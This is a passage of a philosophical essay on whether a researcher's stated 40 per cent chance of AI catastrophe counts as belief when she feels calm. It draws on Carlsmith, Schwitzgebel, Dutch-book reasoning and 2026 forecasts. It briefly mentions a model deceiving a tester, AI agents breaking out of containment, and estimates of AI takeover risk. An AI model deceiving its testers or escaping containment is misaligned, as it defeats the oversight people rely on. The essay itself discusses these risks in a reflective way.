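Acceptance seems better suited to explaining what people do, since it is a policy for deciding. But the barrister accepts that her client is innocent because she has taken the case, and the builder accepts the highest prices because he has a budget to protect. In both cases the practical task comes first and is the reason for accepting the premise. Mara relied on her figure when deciding whether to take the job, so the needs of the job cannot have been her reason. She also had nothing to gain from assuming a danger she didn't think was there. Sperber can more easily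 allow for her decision, because people make pilgrimages and go to war over reflective beliefs, but then it is hard to see how such beliefs fall short of ordinary ones.

Her move shows that she relied on something close to what she says, even though doing so required a sacrifice and she could not picture the danger and was not afraid of it. It does not show that her credence is exactly 0.4, because with so much at stake, a 10 or 70 per cent chance might also have been reason enough to leave.

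## Whether the feeling or the number is better evidence

Even if Mara does believe the 40 per cent, she could be wrong, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on machines, companies and governments, not on her beliefs. Her calm might be a clue to that chance, whatever it reveals about what she believes. Someone can believe that a rope bridge is sound, feel uneasy halfway across, and later learn that the ropes were rotten. Mara, by contrast, believes in a danger but feels at ease. Perhaps she should treat her ease as evidence that 40 per cent is too high.

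### Reasons to trust a calm gut

Carlsmith thinks that a person's gut feeling can be more reliable than their explicit reasoning, and that people who urge others to ignore it are sometimes trying, on purpose or not, to get past a useful defence. A pupil who reads a proof that 1 equals 2 knows it contains a mistake before she finds the line that divides by zero. If she accepted every argument she couldn't fault, she would soon believe many strange things and be easy to swindle. The case for AI catastrophe has several steps, each plausible, about machines that nobody has built yet. Someone can reasonably doubt the whole case without doubting any one step in particular.

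But the pupil has known for years that 1 is not 2, and the card players who sweated before drawing from the bad decks had already lost money on them. Mara has no such experience of a hostile superintelligence. Her calm is evidence against a catastrophe only to the extent that she would be less calm if one were coming. Suppose her instincts are good, and she had a 95 per cent chance of feeling this calm if no catastrophe is coming but only a 30 per cent chance if one is. Her credence of 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying those odds by 30/95 lowers her credence to about 0.17. If she had a 90 per cent chance of feeling this calm even with a catastrophe coming, her credence falls only to about 0.39. The experiments on fear suggest that the second case is closer to hers, because people feel little about dangers that seem far off and that they can't picture, whether or not the dangers are real.

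People's gut feelings also differ. One reader of Carlsmith's essay never needed to picture how AI could kill everyone to feel that it could, because a future without humans had seemed the most likely one since childhood. That feeling is no better evidence than Mara's calm, since the reader had it before hearing anything about AI.

### War and death

Carlsmith gives two examples of people who know that something is coming but don't expect it at gut level. The first is young men who enlist at the start of a war. Some have a false picture of the war, but he thinks others have a true picture that is only abstract. If asked, this second group would agree that the trenches will be unpleasant and that they will probably see friends die. But it is hard to think about trench foot while standing among flags, new uniforms and smiling relatives. They also can't know the particulars, so any vivid picture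 they form will be partly wrong.

He quotes Katja Grace's remark that "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world." She says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet. Her comparison refutes the idea that a danger is unlikely because it feels unreal, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. People in 1935 could also imagine wars that never happened, and those must have felt just as abstract.

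Carlsmith's second example is death. Everybody knows they will die, yet a patient who looks at her own scans and hears a doctor estimate her remaining time in months seems to learn it all over again. Nobody would count her earlier calm as evidence that she would live forever. Carlsmith writes that "realization is an art distinct from belief," and he mentions customs that help people feel what they already know, such as putting ash on their foreheads or fruit on an altar for the dead.

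Both examples, like Dupuy's disbelieved disasters, did happen, so they can only be evidence against staying calm. A fair test would also include the predicted disasters that people dismissed and that never came, which are easy to forget. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suspects that AI doom may partly belong in that group. He compares talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising in pitch but actually loops, and proposes that if 2028 feels basically like June 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

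It is a good idea to say in advance what would make one relax, but Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". People get used to new machines so quickly that how a year feels is a poor measure of change, and a list of events would work better.

### A 42 per cent chance that feels like 10

Carlsmith now worries more about the opposite mistake, in which someone gives too low a number because she feels calm. In his 2023 example, someone is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, will be "scary smart" by her own definition. She would put the chance of doom at 50 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. Her overall figure should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is 42 per cent.

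People may not reach that figure when asked. One person consults her gut feeling, notices nothing alarming and says 10 per cent. A more careful person considers separately the cases where GPT-6 is scary smart and where it isn't, but the model is a long way off, so she only reasons about it and her gut feeling plays no part. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be scary smart, and she puts the chance of doom at 20 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. Her total is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. When the model comes out and she tries it, her gut feeling also affects her estimate, and she says 50 per cent.

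Carlsmith shows what is wrong with this using a bet on a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes, assuming somebody could collect. The careful person agrees today to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. She thinks it would be worth $20 in that case, so she expects to gain $10. But when GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, she thinks the ticket is worth $50 and has to sell it for $30.

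A buyer who knew her well could make the loss certain. Once she is frightened, he offers to sell the ticket back to her for $45. She accepts because she now thinks it is worth $50, and she has lost $15 whether or not doom comes. She would still lose nothing if the model isn't scary smart, so he also offers a side bet in which she wins $3 if it is and loses $12 if it isn't. Those terms are fair for someone who is 80 per cent sure that it will be. She ends up $12 poorer either way, though each bet looked fair or better to her when she made it. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

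The Dutch book shows that her 20 and her 50 are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. She could avoid the loss either by saying 50 now or by sticking to 20 when the model arrives.

### How much more worried one can expect to become

The same reasoning limits the chance a person can give to a large rise in her credence, because a consistent credence is already the weighted average of the ones she might hold later. Suppose hers is 1 per cent. If she thought there was more than a one-in-ten chance that it would one day be 10 per cent, that possibility alone would bring the average above 1 per cent. In general, she should give at most a 1/*x* chance to her credence rising *x*-fold.

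A person can expect to become more worried and still be consistent, provided the increase is small. In an example that Carlsmith owes to Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8 per cent. She is 80 per cent sure that she will pass no sign, in which case her estimate will rise to 10 per cent. If it jumped to 50 per cent instead, something would be wrong with one of her numbers.

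The rule is most restrictive for people who give tiny probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of doom at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Anyone with that figure should see at most a 0.01 per cent chance of ever reaching even 0.2 per cent. Thorstad later called his figure too generous, and he doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all. Someone else might stay below one in a thousand because no paper in *Nature* supports the worry. If such a paper has a 10 per cent chance of appearing, and would take him above 1 per cent, he should already be above one in a thousand. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99 per cent should see at most a 1 per cent chance of ever coming down to 99 per cent.

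Carlsmith broke the rule himself. When he estimated 5 per cent in 2021, he should have given at most even odds that his estimate would ever double, but he more than doubled it soon afterwards. He thinks he may have received enough bad news in between to justify the change, but he is inclined to say he was just wrong. An estimate as low as 5 per cent also implied that he expected to grow less worried as the evidence came in, and he doubts he would have said so if asked. He thinks people should admit a bad estimate rather than defend it for the sake of consistency.

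On her bad evenings, Mara's feelings change a lot but her number hardly moves, so she doesn't break the rule. But suppose each demonstration raised her number from 40 per cent to 70, and it fell back to 40 within a week. At 40, she can give at most a 4/7 chance to reaching 70. At 70, her credence in a safe outcome is 30 per cent, and she can give at most an even chance to its doubling to 60, which would bring her back to 40. So she can give at most a 2/7 chance to one round trip, and about 2 per cent to three in a row. After a few demonstrations she would know that she made the trip every time, and she would have to give up either the 70 or the 40.

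### The nervous flyer

A woman with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board than she does at home. The rule forbids this inconsistency, but Carlsmith agrees that she shouldn't correct it by raising her estimate at home. Why, then, should he give any weight to the fear he expects to feel in front of a superintelligence?

He calls the choice between the feeling and the number a judgment call. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he thinks people close to something often understand it better. He trusts a soldier to know what a casualty is, even if a journalist has the accurate count. He applies this in both directions, so if he expected to feel less afraid later, he would want to be less afraid now. He remembers someone saying in 2018 that they would accept evidence as a reason for concern but "only a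 priori arguments for comfort", and he objects to this double standard.

A feeling is better evidence if the person has seen more, but the frightened flyer hasn't. She learns nothing about aircraft by sitting in one, and she would be just as frightened on a safe plane as on a faulty one. A mechanic's fear when he hears a bearing grind is better evidence, because he would have been calm if the engine had sounded right. Future fear deserves trust when the person would have felt less of it if the facts had been better. A researcher's fear of a new model can meet this condition, for example if she watches the model deceive a tester and would have relaxed if it had admitted the truth. But when Carlsmith heard a human-sounding voice, or saw a picture of a simulated village, he learned almost nothing that he hadn't already predicted.

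The soldier is also a less helpful example than he seems, because he knows what a casualty is but it is the journalist who has the number. Being close to a disaster teaches people how bad it is, but not necessarily how likely another one is. Carlsmith raised his 5 per cent partly because he expected to be very scared, but if fear responds as little to probability as it did in the shock experiments, he might be equally scared by an 8 per cent chance of doom and an 80 per cent one. I think the sounder part of his correction was the division, from which he saw that he was claiming to be 92 per cent sure of safety once such machines existed. He could examine his reasons for that confidence without predicting his feelings.

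In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, Nathan Barnard points out that people are bad at predicting emotional reactions. He had read many accounts by people who came close to death, and some were afraid while others were not. Charles de Gaulle recalled that after being shot while leading his men in the First World War, he found he had no fear of dying.

### After GPT-6 arrived

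A real GPT-6 existed by September 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says it can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. That is probably scary smart by the standards of 2023. Someone who started at 42 per cent in Carlsmith's example should now be at about 50, if she has learned nothing else.

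Researchers and commentators have reported large changes of mind this year, mostly about when very powerful AI will arrive. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes one of the clearest. Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. After three months of rethinking, he expects it by 2030 at the latest, and plausibly by 2027. Progress in mathematics impressed him most. In 2024 AI models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

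Whether he could have seen this coming and changed his mind sooner depends on how likely he had thought it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. When it happened, someone who had given it 7 per cent could raise another credence up to fourteenfold without inconsistency, for example from 5 per cent on superintelligence by 2030 to about 70 per cent, whereas someone who had given it 50 per cent could at most double that credence.

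Patel doesn't say what odds he had given. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that knew so many fields didn't make discoveries by connecting them, so the discoveries probably did surprise him. In that case his explicit view was wrong, and his gut feeling was not simply lagging behind it. But he also spent those three months debating the question, and an argument he could have worked through in January was not new evidence in October. So his change was probably only partly predictable.

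Todd's review of other forecasts suggests that numerical forecasts can share the gut's bias towards normality. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the public. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. He says this was partly because he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast recent trend and the slower old one. Other forecasts overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found progress running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, which they later revised to about 75 per cent.

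In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) contrasts critics who sound reasonable but keep getting AI wrong with experts who sound insane but keep getting it right. He listened to the critics for years. This is a fairly strong argument against judging claims about AI progress by how plausible they sound. It is a much weaker argument about catastrophe, because the experts' record comes from predicting what AI would be able to do. Even if extremely capable AI were certain to arrive, Mara's figure would rise only from 39 to 49 per cent with the same calculation.

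Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, may be a real example of the boat on the river. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1, and that the risk had gone from hypothetical to severe within six to twelve months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that except for the timing, this is remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. If so, Christiano has changed his mind much more about how near the danger is than about how large it is.

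Others have moved the same way more than once. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says he has shortened his timelines "again". Repeated moves in one direction are suspicious if the person could have predicted them, though each may have followed real news. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had warned that their timelines would move in both directions. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him enough that he cut one of the requirements in his forecast from three years to one. His first-hand impression thus became part of the calculation, which is more or less what Carlsmith recommends.

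Even so, people with similar evidence give very different numbers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of AI overtaking every human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure called for a serious plan. Mara's 40 per cent is probably no more exact than theirs, but it is better evidence than her calm because she can say what it depends on and would change it if any of that turned out to be false.

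There is much less evidence about whether feelings have changed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many of his colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. He thinks that time has come, and he scorns people who respond by naming some further feat that would really worry them. He was also still amazed by new results. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, he greeted November's new proofs by repeating the same expletive four times. His reaction is a little like Mara's on a bad evening, although he may not have expected those particular proofs.

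Other reactions have been ordinary. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews GPT-6.2, a later version of the model, as a product. He finds it cleverer but in many ways less useful, and says he is mostly sticking with a rival. Carlsmith had suspected that a feared machine might seem less frightening once people met it in their usual surroundings. But neither Aaronson nor Mowshowitz says how frightened he had expected to be, so we can't tell whether their feelings came to match their numbers, exceeded them or didn't change.

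### What it cost Nathan Barnard

Someone who decides that her number is the better evidence may want to make her feelings match it. Barnard, the student whose depression and loss of motivation followed such a change, reports other drawbacks. He cared less about helping others and more about preserving himself. He thought less clearly and became much worse at judging which causes mattered most. He put off his exams, expected a somewhat lower degree mark, and ran his university's effective altruism group badly. But he also examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and engaged deeply with some philosophical questions.

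Carlsmith said he was sorry, and replied that how to handle gut feelings in practice is a separate question from what they are worth as evidence, though both deserve attention. He had also warned in his essay that making horrible things vivid isn't always productive. Barnard agreed that ideally one would get both right. He said his own views on AI safety had improved somewhat, but not enough to be worth the other effects on him. He suggested that some people should not try to feel their beliefs, but he wasn't advising anyone to change them.

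The two questions are harder to separate than Carlsmith's reply implies, because Barnard's losses included clear thinking. He suspected that, all things considered, feeling his beliefs had made him worse at forming true ones. He also thought he had little to gain from feeling them, since he had always been good at acting on conclusions he didn't feel. Mara seems to have the same ability; she left a job she enjoyed because of a number. If she learned to dread what that number represents, she might do her new job less well.

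## Whether the stated probability is the real belief

Mara's friend could agree that 40 per cent is the best guide she has to the future and still doubt that she believes it. People often rely on a figure without believing it. He suspects that her real opinion is the one she holds as she goes to sleep, that the chance of catastrophe is negligible, perhaps one in a hundred.

Schwitzgebel counts five answers that philosophers have given to questions like this. Some think belief depends on what a person sincerely judges, so Mara believes the 40 per cent. Others think it depends on how she acts and reacts, whatever she says. The other three answers are that she shifts between two beliefs, holds both at once, or is in between believing and not believing. Albahari argues in *Alief or belief?* that the right answer varies from case to case.

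### Fiona on the Skywalk

Gendler and the philosopher Aaron Zimmerman treat a person's judgment as their real belief, and one of Albahari's examples supports them. Fiona, who has a phobia of heights, panics on the Skywalk but still says that it is safe and would bet on it. A visitor who doesn't mind heights says the same and would make the same bet, and we explain this by saying that he believes the Skywalk is safe. Albahari thinks it would be inconsistent to explain Fiona's words and willingness to bet differently.

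A colleague of Mara's might say 40 per cent for the same reasons but be terrified. If his belief explains his arguments and forecasts, it is hard to see why Mara's should need a different explanation. Schwitzgebel could reply that both argue as they do because they tend to judge the chance at 40 per cent, and that the colleague's belief includes much more than this tendency. So the example shows that Mara shares whatever produces the colleague's arguments, but not that she shares everything we mean by his belief.

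### Sensitivity to evidence

Gendler and Zimmerman side with judgment because they think belief belongs to the part of mental life that responds to evidence and argument. Mandelbaum objects that beliefs can resist evidence, and Schwitzgebel adds that habits can change in response to new information. When he starts using a new car park, he soon heads for it without thinking. After someone told him that "LOL" stands for "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his automatic reaction to it changed. He also suspects that Juliet's judgment about racial equality owes a lot to her politics, and that she would be slow to give it up even if good evidence went against it. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* similarly argues that the attitudes people avow and those they act on both respond imperfectly to evidence, and so have equally good claims to be beliefs.

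The criterion can still favour either the stated number or the gut feeling in a particular case. Mara changes her number when she hears a good reason, but no argument has stopped her from being astonished by the next model, so by this criterion the number is her belief. If a researcher had picked up 40 per cent from her teachers and defended it against every objection, her number would meet the criterion much less well. Her gut feeling, which at least responds to new models, might have the better claim to be her belief.

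Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, describe a problem with reserving the word "belief" for states that respond to evidence. People sometimes act on purpose in ways their considered judgments don't explain, and some philosophers explain these actions by alief. If an alief supplies the person's reason for acting, it is hard to tell from an irrational belief. If it supplies no reason, the action hardly looks intentional. Mara isn't astonished on purpose, so an alief could explain her astonishment without this difficulty. But anyone who said that an alief made her join the pension scheme would have to explain how it differed from a belief.

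### Zimmerman on praise and blame

Zimmerman also argues from how we can fairly criticise people for their beliefs. In his example, a man absent-mindedly carries his rubbish to the place where the bin used to be. If he believed the bin was still there, we could call him ignorant or try to convince him that someone had moved it. Neither response would be appropriate, because he would say at once that the bin has moved. Zimmerman concludes that the man doesn't believe the bin is still there, even though he acts as if it were.

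Schwitzgebel agrees that it would mostly be wrong to call such people ignorant or to argue with them, but he thinks we can fairly react in other ways that suit a false belief. Ben, who drives towards the closed bridge, can criticise himself for stupidly thinking it was open, and a passenger can point to the evidence he is neglecting. We can criticise Juliet for assuming that her black students are less intelligent, and a good, well-timed argument for equality might even interrupt a racist reaction. Kaipeng's fellow Stoics can scorn him for being muddled about death.

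Our reactions to the professed belief are mixed too. Juliet deserves praise for weighing the research well, but not for deep egalitarian convictions, and in some settings we could fairly tell her that deep down she doesn't believe in equality. Schwitzgebel concludes that these people deserve a mix of praise and blame, perhaps a different mix in each case, as one would expect if they are in between believing and not believing.

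This reply works better for Juliet than for Ben. A passenger could remind Ben about the bridge, which seems to support Zimmerman, since we usually remind people of things they already know. We can also blame someone for forgetting without thinking that he believed anything false. Even Schwitzgebel says in a note that Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed. He takes knowledge to be a capacity and belief a tendency, so he can say that Ben knows this while only partly believing it. But forgetfulness doesn't explain Juliet's case, because she is unfair to her students even when she has the evidence for equality in mind.

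Nobody could fairly call Mara ignorant of the danger or complacent about it, since she gave up a job she enjoyed because of it. Her calm is also hard to fault, just as we blame a calm lifeguard only if he misses a swimmer. On one of her bad evenings, though, her friend might fairly say, "You told me this would happen." That reproach would be about her forecast of the model, and only indirectly about the 40 per cent.

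### Going by conduct

The philosopher David Hunter held in 2009 that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would serve one's aims if it were true. By that standard, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, but she disowns this belief, much as a smoker might crave a cigarette and wish he didn't. Hunter called such beliefs alienated. Schwitzgebel finds this view appealing. If he had to choose, he would say that Juliet has the racist belief, because that better describes her everyday behavior, and her reflective moments are rare.

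The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a similar view, which Richard (2013) discusses in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*. She thought philosophers put too much trust in sincere assent, since animals and small children have beliefs but don't assent to sentences. She wrote that beliefs should guide "action in the large, not just speech acts", and she judged people's rationality by whether their behaviour was consistent. On her view, someone who says she loves her partner but treats that partner badly is irrational, even if she has made no mistake in logic. Marcus even claimed that nobody can believe an impossibility, so a person who sincerely said that 3 × 17 is 61 would be wrong about her own belief. Richard rejects that claim. He thinks any explanation of belief has to include behaviour, but that Marcus was mistaken to define belief by it.

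A difficulty for Hunter is that nobody says, "I believe the danger is negligible, but that belief is false." Schwitzgebel argues that a person who judges something false is not treating it as true in at least that respect, so alienated belief is always in-between belief.

One of Hunter's examples, which Ouzilou (2017) retells in *Aliénation doxastique, contrôle et expressivité*, avoids this difficulty. A mother notices that her son has become impulsive, learns that his best friend is in prison for drug trafficking, and gets strange phone calls in the middle of the night. She concludes that her son takes drugs, but she wishes she were the kind of mother who couldn't believe this of him, whatever the evidence. She plainly believes it and is at odds with her belief, but she considers it disloyal rather than false. Her case therefore doesn't show that Juliet can fully believe something she judges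 to be false.

Hunter has since changed his account. In *On Believing* (Hunter, 2022), he denies that beliefs are dispositions, and says that to believe something is to be in a position to do, think and feel things in light of a possibility. This may make it easier to credit Mara with the belief, since a person can be in a position to feel dread without feeling it.

Philosophers who judge belief by conduct would say that Kaipeng doesn't believe what he professes. They should mostly accept that Mara believes the probability she states, because she chose her work on that basis. Her calm and her astonishment would be evidence against this if unreflective reactions counted as much as deliberate choices, but it would be odd to let her calm at bedtime outweigh years of work.

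### Shifting, believing both, and being in between

Mara's calm while she goes over the argument in bed already counted against Rowbottom's view that belief shifts with the situation. Schwitzgebel describes another kind of shift in the comments on his blog post *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021). In church on Sunday, Antonio has all the tendencies of a person who believes in God, but on Monday he lapses into living like an atheist. Schwitzgebel says that what Antonio believes depends on how long a period one asks about. Mara perhaps comes closest to full belief on her bad evenings, when she is frightened as well as convinced. If so, she has one belief more fully at some times than at others, rather than switching between two beliefs.

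Fred Sommers thought people like these have two kinds of belief. They take sentences to be true, and they also take the world to be a certain way, as an animal without language might. An atheist who prays in a foxhole denies that God exists but takes the world to contain someone who might help. Mara might similarly take "There is a 40 per cent chance" to be true and take the world to be safe. Schwitzgebel objects that real people don't divide so neatly, since Juliet also has a gut reaction against open racism. Mara doesn't either, because she would feel relieved if the ten years passed safely, and someone who took the world to be safe would have no reason to feel relieved.

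One can also think Mara is in between without accepting Schwitzgebel's profiles. Even if beliefs are stored representations, as Mandelbaum thinks, a representation counts as a belief because of its role in a person's reasoning and conduct, and it might fill that role only partly. Judging by Mara's profile, she would be in between but close to full belief.

### Albahari's test

Albahari thinks a person can count as believing something either because of what they judge to be true or because of how they act and feel. This allows animals to have beliefs. A frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken about what is food, even though it can't weigh evidence. Albahari concludes that the function of belief is to get things right so that a creature can act accordingly, whereas alief only speeds up its reactions.

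Albahari's test for people who seem divided starts with what the person sincerely judges, then compares how they act and feel, apart from their reflective behaviour, with how they would if they believed the opposite. A visitor who believed that the Skywalk was dangerous would not step onto it with sweaty palms and a grin, so the nervous visitor has only an alief that it is dangerous. Fiona behaves just as she would if she believed it was dangerous, so she believes both that it is safe and that it isn't. Albahari says the same of Juliet's two beliefs about race. A man who flips the switch of a lamp he knows is broken has something less than a second belief, because he would stop as soon as he thought about it.

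Mara sleeps well and pays into a pension. This conduct fits a belief in a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe almost as well as a belief that the danger is negligible, so it doesn't tell us which she holds. Her calm when she thinks about the catastrophe fits the belief that the danger is negligible better, but her readiness to feel relief fits it much worse. On balance, her reactions don't amount to a second belief that she is safe.

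The test gives a different result for her forecast that a very good model would exist by now. When the model appears, she reacts as she would if she had believed the opposite, and thinking about her forecast doesn't stop the reaction. She may therefore believe her 40 per cent estimate but only half believe one of the forecasts it is based on.

### Judgment, belief and sincerity

In his Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, H. H. Price reported that nearly all philosophers in the English-speaking world had stopped thinking of belief as a mental occurrence. On the view he described, it is absurd even to ask what kind of occurrence believing is. Judging is an occurrence, however, and on Schwitzgebel's account even a firm judgment may not change how a person otherwise acts and feels. When Mara judges one night that the chance of AI catastrophe is 40 per cent, she may already expect her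 old habits to continue.

Those who side with judgment can answer this by saying that belief is a standing tendency to make the judgment. Kaipeng has that tendency, so Schwitzgebel also needs his own claim that belief includes other tendencies to deny that Kaipeng fully believes what he says about death.

The distinction does help explain why Mara can be sincere without the expected feelings. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have held that people can't sincerely assert what they don't believe. If they are right and Mara only partly believes the 40 per cent, her sincerity would be in doubt. Schwitzgebel suggests that sincerity may require only judgment. Liars say things they judge to be false, but Mara reaches the same figure when she is alone in bed with nobody to impress. Her lack of fear would make her insincere only if she claimed to be afraid.

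He adds that an avowal is partly a commitment. Someone who says her marriage is worth saving commits herself to living as though it were. If she then makes no effort, we may say she never fully believed it without accusing her of lying.

### Choosing a concept of belief

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues that we have some choice about what to count as belief. A coffee mug is clearly not a person, but the facts may not settle whether a conscious robot would be one. When two ways of classifying something fit the facts about equally well, he thinks we can ask which better serves our interests and values.

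Schwitzgebel's main example is Daniel, a graduate student who says sincerely and passionately that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone. But Daniel defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and is condescending to the man who clears his table. Schwitzgebel prefers to say that Daniel doesn't fully believe in equal respect, rather than that he believes in it and fails to act on it. Because "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, he thinks it should refer to the most important thing it plausibly could, and he thinks how people live matters more than what they endorse on reflection.

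Calling Daniel a believer would suggest that the values he professes are what matter, and would encourage philosophers to study what people say at the expense of how they live. It would also let Daniel off too easily, because if believing were only a matter of judging, he could find out whether he believed in equal respect by asking himself, without considering how he treats waiters.

One objection is that Daniel will become defensive if people tell him he doesn't fully believe what he says. Schwitzgebel replies that the evidence on how best to confront prejudice is mixed. Another objection is that philosophers could keep the word "belief" for judgments and still urge people to examine their habits, as Gendler does with alief. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this in principle, but he guesses that philosophers would pay attention to habits sooner if they used "belief" his way, which is a weak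 reason for choosing a definition.

A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about what is useful. Zimmerman also thinks we should choose a concept of belief partly on practical grounds, yet he gives priority to what people do when they are attentive and in control of themselves. The argument also works only if the facts don't settle the question. Mandelbaum would say that Daniel either has a stored representation that low-paid workers deserve equal respect or does not, and that our choices don't affect which is true.

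Jenson (2015) goes further and suggests that beliefs may not exist at all, because people's reports diverge so far from the rest of their behaviour. That seems premature. As Schwitzgebel points out, someone who says a class starts at two usually turns up at two, and most everyday beliefs are like this.

The practical argument also affects Mara and Daniel differently. Daniel's professed belief flatters him, so he benefits from asking whether he lives up to it. But if Mara had to feel dread before she could say she believed her own estimate, she would have a reason to frighten herself, and Barnard's experience suggests that this could make her unhappier and worse at her work. Schwitzgebel includes emotional reactions in how a person lives, but his argument doesn't require them to count as much as Mara's choices.

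### A forecaster, a colleague and Mara

A forecaster combining estimates from several researchers needs Mara's judgment, because it reflects her evidence. If he replaced her 40 per cent with 1 per cent because she was calm, he would mostly be recording how hard the catastrophe is to picture. The source of her figure matters more to him. Suppose that Mara and a colleague both say 40 per cent and a third researcher says 10. The average is 30 per cent. If Mara simply copied her colleague, the forecaster has counted one opinion twice, and the average of the two independent estimates is 25 per cent. He can correct for this without deciding whether she believes the number.

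A colleague who relies on Mara under pressure needs to know how she will act when she has little time to think. Suppose a company is about to release a model, and a worrying test result arrives ten minutes before the deadline. Mara would probably argue well for a delay if she had a week. With ten minutes, and a room full of people who expect her to approve the release, she may fall back on her sense that this is an ordinary day. Her calm might help her think clearly, or it might keep her from seeing that the result is urgent. The colleague can't tell which from her change of career, because she had time to think that over. He would learn more from how she handled the last surprise, or from a rehearsal.

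Mara asks whether she lives by her convictions. Reviewing the case for 40 per cent would only help her judge whether the figure is right. Schwitzgebel ends his paper with the sixteenth-century Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that someone who neglects his parents doesn't really know that this is wrong. Schwitzgebel is more lenient, and would give such a person some credit for sincere judgment, especially if he felt guilty. By either standard, Mara should look at what she does when taking the danger seriously is inconvenient. She could ask whether she has chosen research problems because they matter or because they are easy to publish, and whether she has ever kept quiet about a flaw in a model because her manager wanted to release it.
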